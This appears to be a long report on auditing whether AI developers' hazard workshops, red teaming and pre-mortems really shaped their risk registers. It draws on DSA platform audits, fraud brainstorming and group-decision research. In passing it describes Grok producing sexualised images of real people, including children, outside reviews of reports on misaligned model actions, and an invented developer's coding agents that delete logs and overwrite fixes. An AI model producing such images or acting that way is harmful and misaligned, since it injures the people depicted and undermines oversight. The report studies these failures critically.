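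Records are much harder to fake together when different people control them. To support a false account of the February red teaming, someone would have to forge test logs showing agents that fought over a setting, messages between testers, and a change on a server that another team runs. This is possible, but it would take several people's cooperation, and most people who run an exercise as a ritual wouldn't make that effort.

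### What a signature proves

Financial auditors have long had to test controls that consist mostly of someone's judgement. In a *management review control*, a knowledgeable person checks a set of figures or an estimate for errors. Deciding whether a hazard belongs in the register is a similar task.

In *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020) drew on 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with the companies' auditors. They point out that a reviewer's initials show that the reviewer saw a document, but not how good the review was. Pressure to reach an earnings target may lead a reviewer to discount bad news, and a launch date could easily have the same effect on a head of security.

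Auditors had often responded by asking for more documents. The companies complained that each new document about a subjective judgement led to more questions, which then required more documents. Fogarty and colleagues recommend relying more on observation and interviews. The study's emphasis on the cost of paperwork isn't surprising, since two bodies linked to auditors and financial executives supported it and the eight companies were volunteers, but the point about initials doesn't depend on who paid for the research.

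In a disposition log, a revised reason is better evidence of review than a signature. The invented developer's reason for rejecting the hazard about deleted logs became more specific after a colleague objected to the first draft. An auditor who finds both versions can see that at least one person read the row critically. If no reason in a log was ever revised, the first drafts may have been very good, or nobody may have read them.

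### Interviewing participants separately

The auditor should interview participants one at a time, without their manager and before they have reread the minutes. The most useful questions are about what minutes tend to leave out, such as what surprised the participant, which hazard took longest to discuss, and what the participant expected to happen to that hazard afterwards.

People who took part in a real exercise usually agree on the main events but remember different details, such as an argument about backups or how hot the room was. After a ritual exercise, people may struggle to remember any hazard, or may describe the session in the same phrases as the minutes. It is a particularly bad sign if nobody remembers discussing a hazard that is listed in the register as coming from the session.

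The auditor can ask the person who made the decisions a different kind of question, such as what evidence would have led them to accept a hazard they rejected. Someone who considered the hazard should be able to answer easily. If they say that nothing could have changed the decision, they probably didn't seriously consider it.

A company can coach its staff before the interviews or send them the minutes to refresh their memory. The auditor can ask each person whether anyone helped them prepare, and can start with people the organiser didn't suggest. Memory is unreliable, so forgetting a hazard from a session six months ago is much weaker evidence than forgetting one from last week.

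### Watching a live session

Fogarty and colleagues think that attending a meeting gives far better evidence than reading the calendar invitation and the slides. An auditor in the room can see whether the leader follows up an unwelcome point, and whether anyone asks what it would mean for the launch. In a ritual session, the organiser may bring a finished list, thank everyone for their comments and leave it unchanged.

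The same study describes how companies can spoil this test. They can meet beforehand, without the auditor, and agree on what to decide in the formal session. If a session moves smoothly from each hazard to an agreed answer, the answers might have been settled earlier. The auditor's presence can also discourage people from speaking or encourage a manager to be unusually patient.

Choosing the session at short notice leaves less time to rehearse. The auditor can also compare observed sessions with unobserved ones. If three pre-mortems with an auditor in the room produced about 20 candidate hazards each, and three without one produced about five each, the unobserved sessions were probably less serious. But a company's sessions differ in subject and size, so only a large difference would mean much.

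### Repeating the exercise

In reperformance, an independent team repeats the work without seeing the original results. Horizon scans are the easiest to repeat, because the second team can read the same sources for the same months. The team can repeat red teaming only if the company still has the same version of the system. A pre-mortem is harder to repeat, because much of its value comes from what particular staff know, and those staff will remember the first session.

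If the original exercise was real, its list will probably include some hazards that took knowledge of the company to find, and the new team will rediscover some of the rest. If it was done for show, the original list will look generic beside the new one, and the company's engineers may recognise the new team's hazards as things they had worried about for months.

In a quicker version of this test, the auditor can give a language model a short description of the project and ask it to list hazards. If every hazard the company's session produced is also on the model's list, either the session added very little or a model wrote its results.

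A company can undermine reperformance by giving the new team too much help in its briefing, or by supplying tidied-up documents that leave out shared files and awkward permissions. The auditor should choose the team and ask for the same documents the original participants had.

Using two new teams also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the auditor has two teams repeat the invented developer's scenario workshop. One finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 6 in common, so they have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different hazards. The basic formula from animal counting gives 20 × 15/6, or 50 in all. It can be biased when the numbers are small. The statistician Chapman's version corrects for this:

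(20 + 1) × (15 + 1)/(6 + 1) − 1 = 47.

By this estimate, both teams missed 18 hazards.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six such formulas in simulated software inspections, under 48 combinations of conditions. Chapman's formula led to the best decisions about whether to inspect the software again. It allows for one inspector being better than the other but assumes that every defect is equally easy to find.

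Hazards aren't equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100, of which 20 are obvious and 80 obscure. Each team finds 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, or 12 + 8 = 20 hazards. On average, the two lists share about 7 obvious hazards and 1 obscure one, or 8 in all. Chapman's formula then gives an estimate of 48, less than half the true number, because the obvious hazards inflate the overlap.

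Shared blind spots are even worse. If there were another 50 hazards that neither team could have thought of, perhaps because everyone had trained in the same field, the estimate would still be 48.

Tests on real documents support the same conclusion. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used inspections in which software professionals at NASA reviewed documents whose defects were already known. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no formula was accurate enough. This doesn't really contradict the simulations, since a formula can give a poor count and still be good enough to show that another inspection is worthwhile.

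*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also found that unmet assumptions make the estimate too low, and improved the estimate with a correction based on experience. Nobody has the experience to work out such a correction for unprecedented hazards.

The estimate also depends on who decides which hazards match. "Agents overwrite a security fix" and "old changes undo new ones" might count as one hazard or two. In the example, the estimate would have been 66 with 4 matches and 36 with 8. A company that wants a reassuring number has an interest in generous matching, so the auditor should assign the matching to someone who doesn't know which answer the company would prefer.

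A large gap between the estimated number of hazards and the number found is a warning that the search should continue. A small gap is much less informative, because two teams with the same blind spots would also produce one. A company that has found 29 hazards out of an estimated 47 should not report that it has found "62% of its hazards."

### How much access each test needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support. They don't discuss these six tests, but the access they describe at each level suggests which ones an auditor could run:

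| Level | Relevant access | What the auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff, and a small amount of internal information | Forward tracing of records that the company chooses to supply |
| 2, moderate | At least several months, records of decisions, and interviews with staff in several functions | Tracing in both directions, dates in the official records, separate interviews, and repetition of selected tests |
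| 3, high | Several years, authority to examine any decision, and continuous access to relevant internal messages | Everything at level 2, plus a search for unofficial drafts and observation of live sessions |
| 4, very high | Continuous access, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams that don't depend on one another | Everything at level 3, plus surprise observation and fully independent reperformance |

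At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them and can't detect gaps between its documents and its practice, such as a hazard workshop that was only a ritual. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for frontier AI companies, so in many early audits, auditors may be unable to tell whether a workshop was real.

Level 2 is better suited to the problem. It can reveal negligence and differences between policy and practice in the areas the auditor examines. That is probably enough to catch most ritual exercises, since the people who run them seldom think they are deceiving anyone. Level 2 is less likely to catch a company that forges its records. An auditor would need level 3 or 4 for that.

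In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027, if companies and others invested enough. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

Those estimates cover a whole audit, including technical tests of the models. Only one of the six tests, repeating the red teaming, requires access to a model. A company could let a level 1 auditor read its slips, drafts and messages about hazards, and sit in on a session, without exposing its most valuable secrets. This would cost little compared with the rest of the audit, and a company would struggle to justify refusing on grounds of secrecy, since its workshop notes are less sensitive than its models.

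### Wording for three findings

The auditor should report on each exercise separately, because a company can take its red teaming seriously but not its horizon scan. Three findings are enough: the company used the results, it did not use them, or the auditor cannot tell.

An exercise can count as "used" even if it left the register unchanged, provided that someone considered the results and had good reasons for changing nothing. The wording would then be: "The company considered the results and left the register unchanged, for reasons that we tested." "Used" doesn't mean that the exercise found everything it should have.

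An auditor needs positive evidence to conclude "not used", such as an admission that nobody read the results. Fogarty and colleagues note that auditors often treat a missing document as proof that a control didn't operate, which is unfair to a company that held a good discussion but kept poor notes. Missing records should usually lead to "cannot tell". But the auditor should also report them as a separate failure, so that a company can't escape a bad finding by throwing its records away.

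In their own examples of audit conclusions, Brundage and colleagues name the access or the checks behind each one, which stops readers from assuming that the auditor looked at everything. The following wording does the same. The red teaming is the invented developer's exercise from February, and the other two exercises are further inventions:

| Finding | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Used | "The company used the results of its February red teaming to decide what belongs in the register. We followed all 15 candidate hazards from the testers' notes to a decision. Two new entries first appear after the testers reported the behaviour, and we found no earlier draft of either in the register's version history or in the project's messages. We do not credit the exercise with finding two other entries, which the company had drafted before it began." |
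| Not used | "The company did not use the results of its October horizon scan. The organiser sent a list of signals to the register's maintainer, who told us that nobody had considered it. We found no decision, register change or new control that refers to any of the signals. The company had an opportunity to correct these facts and did not dispute them." |
| Cannot tell | "We cannot tell whether the company used the results of its November pre-mortem. The register gained an entry two days later, but the facilitator had thrown away the slips, and participants disagreed about whether they had discussed the hazard. The slips or a dated draft might have settled the question. The company's own procedure required it to keep the slips, and we report that failure separately. Readers should not take this finding as assurance that the exercise was real." |

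## What past audits of risk identification found

Outsiders have checked how well organizations search for risks, though seldom at AI companies. The largest online platforms in the European Union must look for harms their services could cause, and an independent firm audits their work every year. In the United States, financial auditors must meet during each audit to brainstorm how the client could be committing fraud, and inspectors later check whether they did this properly.

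### What the Digital Services Act asks auditors to examine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

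The article lists four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. For the last three, it covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a platform can't leave out a harm just because it has never happened.

Article 37 requires an independent audit each year. The platform hires the auditor, who gives an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific improvements. The platform then publishes the report.

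Article 13 of Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets rules for these audits, is unusually close to what an auditor of hazard workshops needs. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* quotes its central question, "whether the audited provider has diligently identified, analyzed, and assessed the systemic risks". The auditor must examine how the platform identified risks, which sources of information it used and how it collected them. The auditor also asks whether the platform drew on scientific and technical knowledge, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. An auditor could ask an AI developer nearly all of these questions unchanged, but would also have to ask whether the answers altered the risk assessment.

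### The first 19 audits

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 reports for their opinions on Article 34 and on Article 35, which requires platforms to reduce the risks they find. Most opinions were positive or positive with comments. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued disclaimers, meaning they declined to give an opinion. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative opinions on these articles.

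EY's audit of YouTube is typical of the favourable reports. According to Holznagel, EY "inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds, and rationale" for the probability and severity of each risk. It is unclear whether EY questioned those criteria or formed its own view of the risks. EY expressed no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, although algorithms that choose what people watch are an obvious place to look for risks.

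X's auditor, the consultancy FTI, went further. X's *Independent Audit* (2024) contains these opinions on Article 34:

| Duty | FTI's opinion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | Positive with comments | The assessment was logical and detailed, but X finished it after the deadline. |
| Consider how its own systems and policies influence those risks | Negative | FTI had "not seen evidence" that X did this "in a robust and effective way". |
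| Keep the supporting documents for three years | No conclusion | FTI asked for the documents several times and never received them. |

In assessing the sale of illegal products, for example, X listed five risks and five controls, but didn't link any control to a particular risk or state how much it would help. X then halved its risk score. X had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, and FTI also objected that X treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk. X hadn't assessed the harm that leaving those posts up could cause.

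FTI's positive opinion on X's risk identification is hard to reconcile with the missing documents. FTI relied mainly on the finished assessment and on interviews with people who had helped write it. Without the supporting documents, FTI couldn't trace any risk back to its source or find out whether X had considered other risks and dropped them. Even the most critical of the 19 audits therefore provides little evidence about how X searched for risks.

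"No conclusion" was a fair opinion on the missing documents because FTI couldn't tell whether X had lost them, withheld them or never written them. The report's summary is less careful and states as fact that X doesn't preserve them.

### X replaces its auditor

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. According to Albert, X cited the European Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, another accounting firm. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds.

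BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases on duties the Commission is investigating. Albert reports that BDO followed this advice. KPMG, however, found that X received only positive opinions on individual duties, some with comments, and a negative overall opinion because of the many investigations. The two accounts are compatible if KPMG was describing only the duties on which BDO reached a conclusion.

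X replaced a firm that had criticised its risk assessment with one that would predictably say less about it. A company may change auditors for good reasons, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence. Not every criticised company replaces its auditor, however. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row.

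### KPMG's count of the second round

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and describes a "steady improvement". KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. Its figures for all duties together are much better than those for the duty to identify and assess risks:

| Opinion | All duties, first round | All duties, second round | Identifying and assessing risks, second round |
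|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% | 32% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% | 45% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Unable to conclude | Left out | Left out | 18% |

Leaving out the auditors who reached no conclusion, as KPMG does for all duties combined, would raise the 32% only to 39%. Platforms do better on duties like designating a single point of contact, as one would expect, because these are easy to do and check.

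The overall improvement is also hard to interpret. Platforms may have got better, but auditors may have become more lenient, and the second round included services that the first did not. When auditors withhold opinions on difficult cases, those cases drop out of the percentages, which can make the results look better.

Auditors in both rounds found weaknesses in how platforms assess new features before launch, when an unprecedented hazard is most likely to appear. In the first round, according to Albert, at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a launch requires a new risk assessment. They did not name a launch that should have had one. In the second round, auditors still asked for better documentation of these assessments.

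### Should auditors check the procedure or the answer?

Auditors have a reasonable case for concentrating on procedure. The law has no agreed standard for how many risks a platform should find or how severe it should consider them, so an auditor who disagreed with the platform might only be substituting their own judgement for the platform's. The Commission may also have evidence that auditors haven't seen, which is the reason they give for withholding opinions during investigations. Albert thinks they also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

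Some auditors have set written limits on their role. EY's agreement with Meta rules out opinions on how to interpret the law. The second-round report that X (2025) published describes the audit's purpose as evaluating X's "systems and processes".

Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not just the steps a company took to comply. If an auditor accepts the platform's definition of a vague term, the audit only tests whether the platform met a standard it set for itself. Holznagel admits that most of Article 13's detailed rules concern how the platform assessed its risks, which gives the auditors some support. But nothing in Article 37 allows them to skip a duty because the Commission is investigating it. EY couldn't blame Facebook for the gap either, since it reported that the company had cooperated fully.

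Campaign groups have criticised the risk assessments themselves. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concludes that the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which concentrates on public debate and elections, found no substantive progress in the second set. *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes a more positive Commission official, who considered the first audits largely a success and said many companies were already correcting problems.

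The auditors are right that nobody can certify that a company has found all its risks. But they could check much more than scoring criteria without having to claim they know the right answer. The invented developer's disposition log would probably do very well in an inspection like EY's, which would miss the three entries drafted too early. An auditor can find those entries by comparing dates, without judging how dangerous the agents are.

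### What the Commission found at Temu and AliExpress

The European Commission has shown that an outsider can test a risk assessment against evidence. According to its *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the online marketplace Temu based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping and included too little evidence about its own service. A list of hazards that would fit any other project has the same weakness.

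The Commission also had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission combined these results with data from customs and market surveillance authorities and concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often shoppers would encounter illegal products. KPMG notes that Temu had published no DSA audit by December 2025.

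In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far. Ernicke's *Digital Services Act* reports that the company had judged the extent of illegal products from a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) adds that the fine covered conduct until at least June 2025 and that AliExpress considers it disproportionate. AliExpress's first auditor had declined to give an opinion on its risk assessment, and so gave no warning of the serious failure the regulator later found.

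In preliminary findings, the Commission also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta hadn't adequately considered outside evidence. This account comes from Sarah K (2026), *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, published by a campaign group.

Buying chargers reveals harm that is already happening, so it can't show whether a company has missed an unprecedented hazard. But an auditor can test an AI developer's factual claims in a similar way, as the engineer at the invented developer did by trying to delete a log.

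### Grok and the third round

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could ask Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok produced at 23,000 or more. She found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of such images on its platform as low risk.

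Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. The hazard, that Grok could undress people in photographs, had a precedent in other apps. X missed it because it had left Grok out of the assessment. Hazard workshops can miss hazards in the same way when they start from an incomplete diagram of the system.

In 2024, FTI recommended under Article 34 that X make sure its risk assessments "include all current platform elements". This was one of the recommendations X declined to carry out. Nobody knows whether following it would have led X to find the problem with Grok, but X would have had to explain leaving out a chatbot that millions of people could use on its platform.

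Companies were still publishing the third round of reports in early December 2026. According to Scott and Jahangir, X now acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as content made elsewhere. When Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December, the Commission was still investigating Grok and hadn't decided whether X's risk assessment broke the law.

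### Fraud brainstorming in financial audits

American auditors have had to brainstorm about fraud since 2002, when their professional body issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The audit team meets to discuss how managers could falsify the company's accounts and hide it, and how someone could steal from the company. Members must set aside any belief that the managers are honest. This frees them to voice suspicions about people they work with, much as a pre-mortem frees staff to criticise a plan. The team must record how and when it held the discussion, who took part and what they discussed.

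In January 2007 the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, published its inspectors' observations on how auditors dealt with fraud. Some teams held no brainstorming session about fraud. Others held one only after planning the audit and starting work, or held it without key members of the team. Inspectors also saw that some auditors documented their consideration of fraud by ticking off items on standard checklists, and that some failed to respond properly to warning signs they had identified.

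The regulator didn't publish how often any of this happened, and its inspectors don't choose audits at random, so we can't tell from the observations how common the failures were. But professional auditors sometimes skipped a required brainstorming meeting, even though they knew inspectors might read their files. Others held it too late to be much use, because a team that has already chosen its tests has to redo its plan to act on a new idea.

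An inspector can tell from a calendar and an attendance list whether a session was missed, late or poorly attended. It is harder to tell whether a session held on time with the right people made any difference, but researchers have made some progress.

Tina Carpenter (2007) tested the brainstorming requirement in an experiment with audit teams. The teams produced fewer ideas in total than their members had listed separately, but more good ones, including some that nobody had listed beforehand. After brainstorming, they also rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had individually, particularly when the case contained fraud. This is better evidence than most studies of hazard workshops offer, because Carpenter knew whether each case contained fraud.

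For *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* (2010), Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins collected reports from 179 auditors on brainstorming sessions held during real audits. They rated each session's quality by who attended and how they communicated, how the session was structured and timed, and how much effort the team made. After high-quality sessions, warning signs of fraud were more likely to lead to higher risk ratings, and higher ratings were more likely to lead to changes in the team's tests.

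This is forward tracing on a large scale. At a company that has held dozens of hazard workshops, an auditor could similarly check whether the hazards that staff rated highest received more controls. An important weakness of the study is that the auditors described both the session and what followed it, so someone who wanted to look diligent could have exaggerated both. The study also doesn't show that better sessions caught more fraud.

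A prominent study by James Hunton and Anna Gold (2010) should no longer count as evidence. It reported a large field experiment that compared open discussion with sessions in which people wrote down ideas alone or took turns. The journal retracted it in 2012, and Bentley University, where Hunton had worked, later concluded that he had fabricated the data.

Fraud is also a much easier subject than unprecedented hazards. Auditors can study many past frauds, and methods such as recording sales too early tend to recur, so a team may think of the usual ones even in a mediocre session. A team looking for a new way that AI agents could fail has no past examples of it to study, so the quality of its session probably matters more.

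### Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

AI developers have begun to let outsiders review their risk reports. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned actions by its models, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. METR had more access than most outside reviewers get, which let it comment on evidence that the public never saw.

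But Anthropic had chosen the subject before METR began its review. A reviewer in that position can object that the report omits a way for a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe. The review isn't designed to show whether Anthropic has overlooked a different kind of hazard, or whether someone suggested one and a manager rejected it.

METR's 2025 review for OpenAI had a similar limit. It covered how OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI had already identified both dangers.

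No published review seems to have examined how an AI developer searched for hazards, including which sources its staff read, whom they consulted and what happened to the candidate hazards they rejected. The companies invite the reviewers and largely decide what to ask them, and a reviewer with a few weeks will naturally concentrate on the most catastrophic risks in the report. Still, asking for the disposition log would take little time, and learning that there isn't one would be informative. Six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors, who could also ask for the log, although their loose brief doesn't require it.

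The DSA may bring the first regular check of this kind to a leading AI developer. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and that OpenAI must comply by the end of December 2026. If the timetable is like X's, the first audited year will run until about the end of 2027. The auditor will then have to examine how OpenAI identified ChatGPT's risks. The DSA would still not cover the invented developer's coding agents, which only its own staff use.

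## Checking who took part

Auditors who check online platforms under EU law must ask whether a platform tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. An AI developer's auditor can ask a similar question about a hazard workshop, starting with the attendance list. If everyone on it trained in the same field and reports to the same manager, the workshop probably missed hazards that a colleague elsewhere in the company could have named. But a varied list doesn't show that the participants shared their different knowledge, because people often leave a meeting without saying what only they know.

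### What only one person knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three hypothetical candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight strengths, and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member read about only two of that candidate's strengths but all four weaknesses. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate, even though their members had all the facts between them and the researchers had warned them that they might have different information.

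Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The facts that everyone shares point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know separately. Shared facts are more likely to come up, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person in a group of four has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4) of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance. In a group of eight, the figures are 94% and 30%, so a bigger meeting widens the gap. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

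In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 such studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups, according to Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Groups that pooled more of their members' separate knowledge made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56, as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Still, 23 of the 44 groups that Sharika and colleagues analysed chose correctly. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose an inferior option most of the time even though their members had a common goal and a financial incentive.

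Sharing all the facts may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job applicants, then a record of a discussion that included all the facts. People still hardly ever found the best applicant.

A hazard search is easier in one respect, because nobody has to agree on a single answer, and a hazard that only one person knows of can still go on the list. The harder part comes later, when someone who already thinks the agents are safe reads about an unfamiliar hazard and gives it little weight.

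The order of discussion also matters. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved a hidden profile, compared with 7% of groups that began with preferences. A facilitator should therefore ask what people know about the system before anyone says whether it is ready to launch.

### Differences in training, job and opinion

The evidence on which differences help is uneven. Including people from a different discipline probably helps. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which medical professionals joined the red teaming of healthcare AI and found critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

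There is more advice than evidence about which roles and levels of seniority to include. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a system's operators to attend its what-if sessions, which is sensible but not a research finding. Klein's story about the quiet team member who knew that an algorithm was too slow is a single anecdote. Junior staff often know how a system really behaves, but nobody seems to have measured how many hazards a workshop misses without them.

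Outsiders may contribute more when they join people who already know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify a suspect from clues. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but when the clues were divided among members, they did worse than groups of acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. This suggests adding outsiders to an existing team instead of assembling a panel of strangers. However, the experiment tested familiarity, not independence, and a stranger to the team can still depend on the product's success.

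Some experiments have tested differences of opinion more directly. In Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues' *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, 135 groups of three chose between job applicants, and groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best one. In an earlier experiment, Stasser and Titus found no benefit from splitting a group between two wrong candidates. But the seven groups that chose the best candidate even though the information was divided among their members all happened to include at least two people who favoured that candidate from the start. A company should therefore invite at least one person, and preferably more, who doubts that the agents are ready.

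Any extra people will add hazards to the list, whatever their background. The two teams in Potts's study of the warfarin service had the same mix of professions, yet their lists matched poorly. If lawyers and engineers produce different lists, the auditor can't assume that their professions explain the difference.

### Do people from different backgrounds notice different AI harms?

An early test came from Google in January 2024. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people try to make a chatbot produce hate speech, stereotypes and other harmful content. When an attack targeted a demographic group, annotators from that group judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases. For other annotators, the figure is 30% in the paper's text but 39% in its table. The higher figure is more plausible because the table also gives 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes,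 though these can't average 39% either.

Of the individual differences, only the one for hate speech was statistically significant. Members of the targeted group objected more often than other annotators to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. The other annotators seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

These annotators were judging conversations that other people had produced. Weidinger and colleagues also compared the red-teamers and found no significant difference in success between those attacking their own group and those attacking another. The study is therefore evidence that background affects which harms people recognise, but not that it helps them find new ones.

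A larger study shows how averages can hide useful differences. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. On average, the groups differed little. If a Black rater and a White rater scored how harmful an image was to them personally, the Black rater's score had a 57% chance of being higher, where 50% would mean no difference.

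The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They looked for images that the first panel would usually call unsafe and the second would call safe. Panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each caught 24 to 28 such images out of 450 that concerned bias (only 5% or 6%), but a panel without that group would probably have missed them. The researchers had chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

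The groups' answers were closer when people rated how harmful *others* would find an image. For the same two groups, the figure fell from 57% to 53%. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found that the gap between the two kinds of rating varied with gender and ethnicity. An organiser should ask participants what would harm them as well as what might harm other people, since the second question alone misses some of the differences between their answers.

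Which characteristics of participants matter depends on the subject. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a dataset of 107,620 online comments in which religious leaning, age and sexuality had the clearest effects on how toxic people found a comment. This gives little reason to expect that ethnicity or age would help someone notice that backups are waiting behind routine jobs. For coding agents on a company's own infrastructure, people's field and daily work are probably better guides to whom to invite. Demographic background deserves much more weight for a chatbot that talks to the public.

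### Asking people who would be affected

Kim and colleagues studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are stereotyped as less able. Each spent about 45 minutes drawing on their own experience to try to make a chatbot express that prejudice. For example, a private tutor had heard that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and had the chatbot play one of those parents gossiping after an interview.

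Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that other people would have found less. It does show that the work can harm participants, whose distress rose sharply. Five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. A company that asks people to look for harms to themselves should screen them for risk, let them stop and offer support afterwards, as this study did.

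Red-teamers inside companies often know little about the people affected. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes them working with differing ideas of harm and too little guidance or user research. One remedy in the EU's Code of Practice, as CSET (2025) summarises it, is for companies to gather information about a risk by interviewing laypeople as well as experts.

Members of the public may know better than any engineer what a failure would do to them, though they can't be expected to know how agents share a job queue. The invented developer could ask a customer that runs payroll on its service what would happen if the customer's data disappeared the day before payday. The answer could change the severity rating of an existing entry in the register, even if it didn't add a new cause.

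### From the invitation list to the register

The auditor should first compare the people invited with the people who came. Absences matter most when they follow a pattern, such as when the missing people are all critics who were invited the evening before. The auditor should also check who left early and ask whether anyone removed names from an earlier draft of the list.

The fictional developer invited 11 people to its pre-mortem, and eight came. The customer support manager missed it because of an innocent scheduling clash, but nobody from that department attended any of the later exercises either, so customer support had no say in any of them.

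Next, the auditor matches the participants to the subject areas in the register, such as access permissions, backups and customer data. Each area should have had at least one participant with working knowledge of it. A job title is weak evidence of that, because a director of infrastructure may not have restored a backup for ten years. The auditor should also add areas from an outside list, such as the five broad types of risk in the EU Code, because the register won't include a subject that everyone has overlooked.

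Pay and reporting lines show who had a reason to keep quiet. The auditor can ask who sets each participant's bonus, whether it depends on the launch date, and who decides whether to renew an outside tester's contract. At the invented developer, the head of security approves the outside testers' contract and also decides what happens to their findings, so the testers bring outside knowledge but aren't fully independent. It would help to move the contract to internal audit and to pay testers for their time, as Weidinger and colleagues did to avoid giving people a reason to rush.

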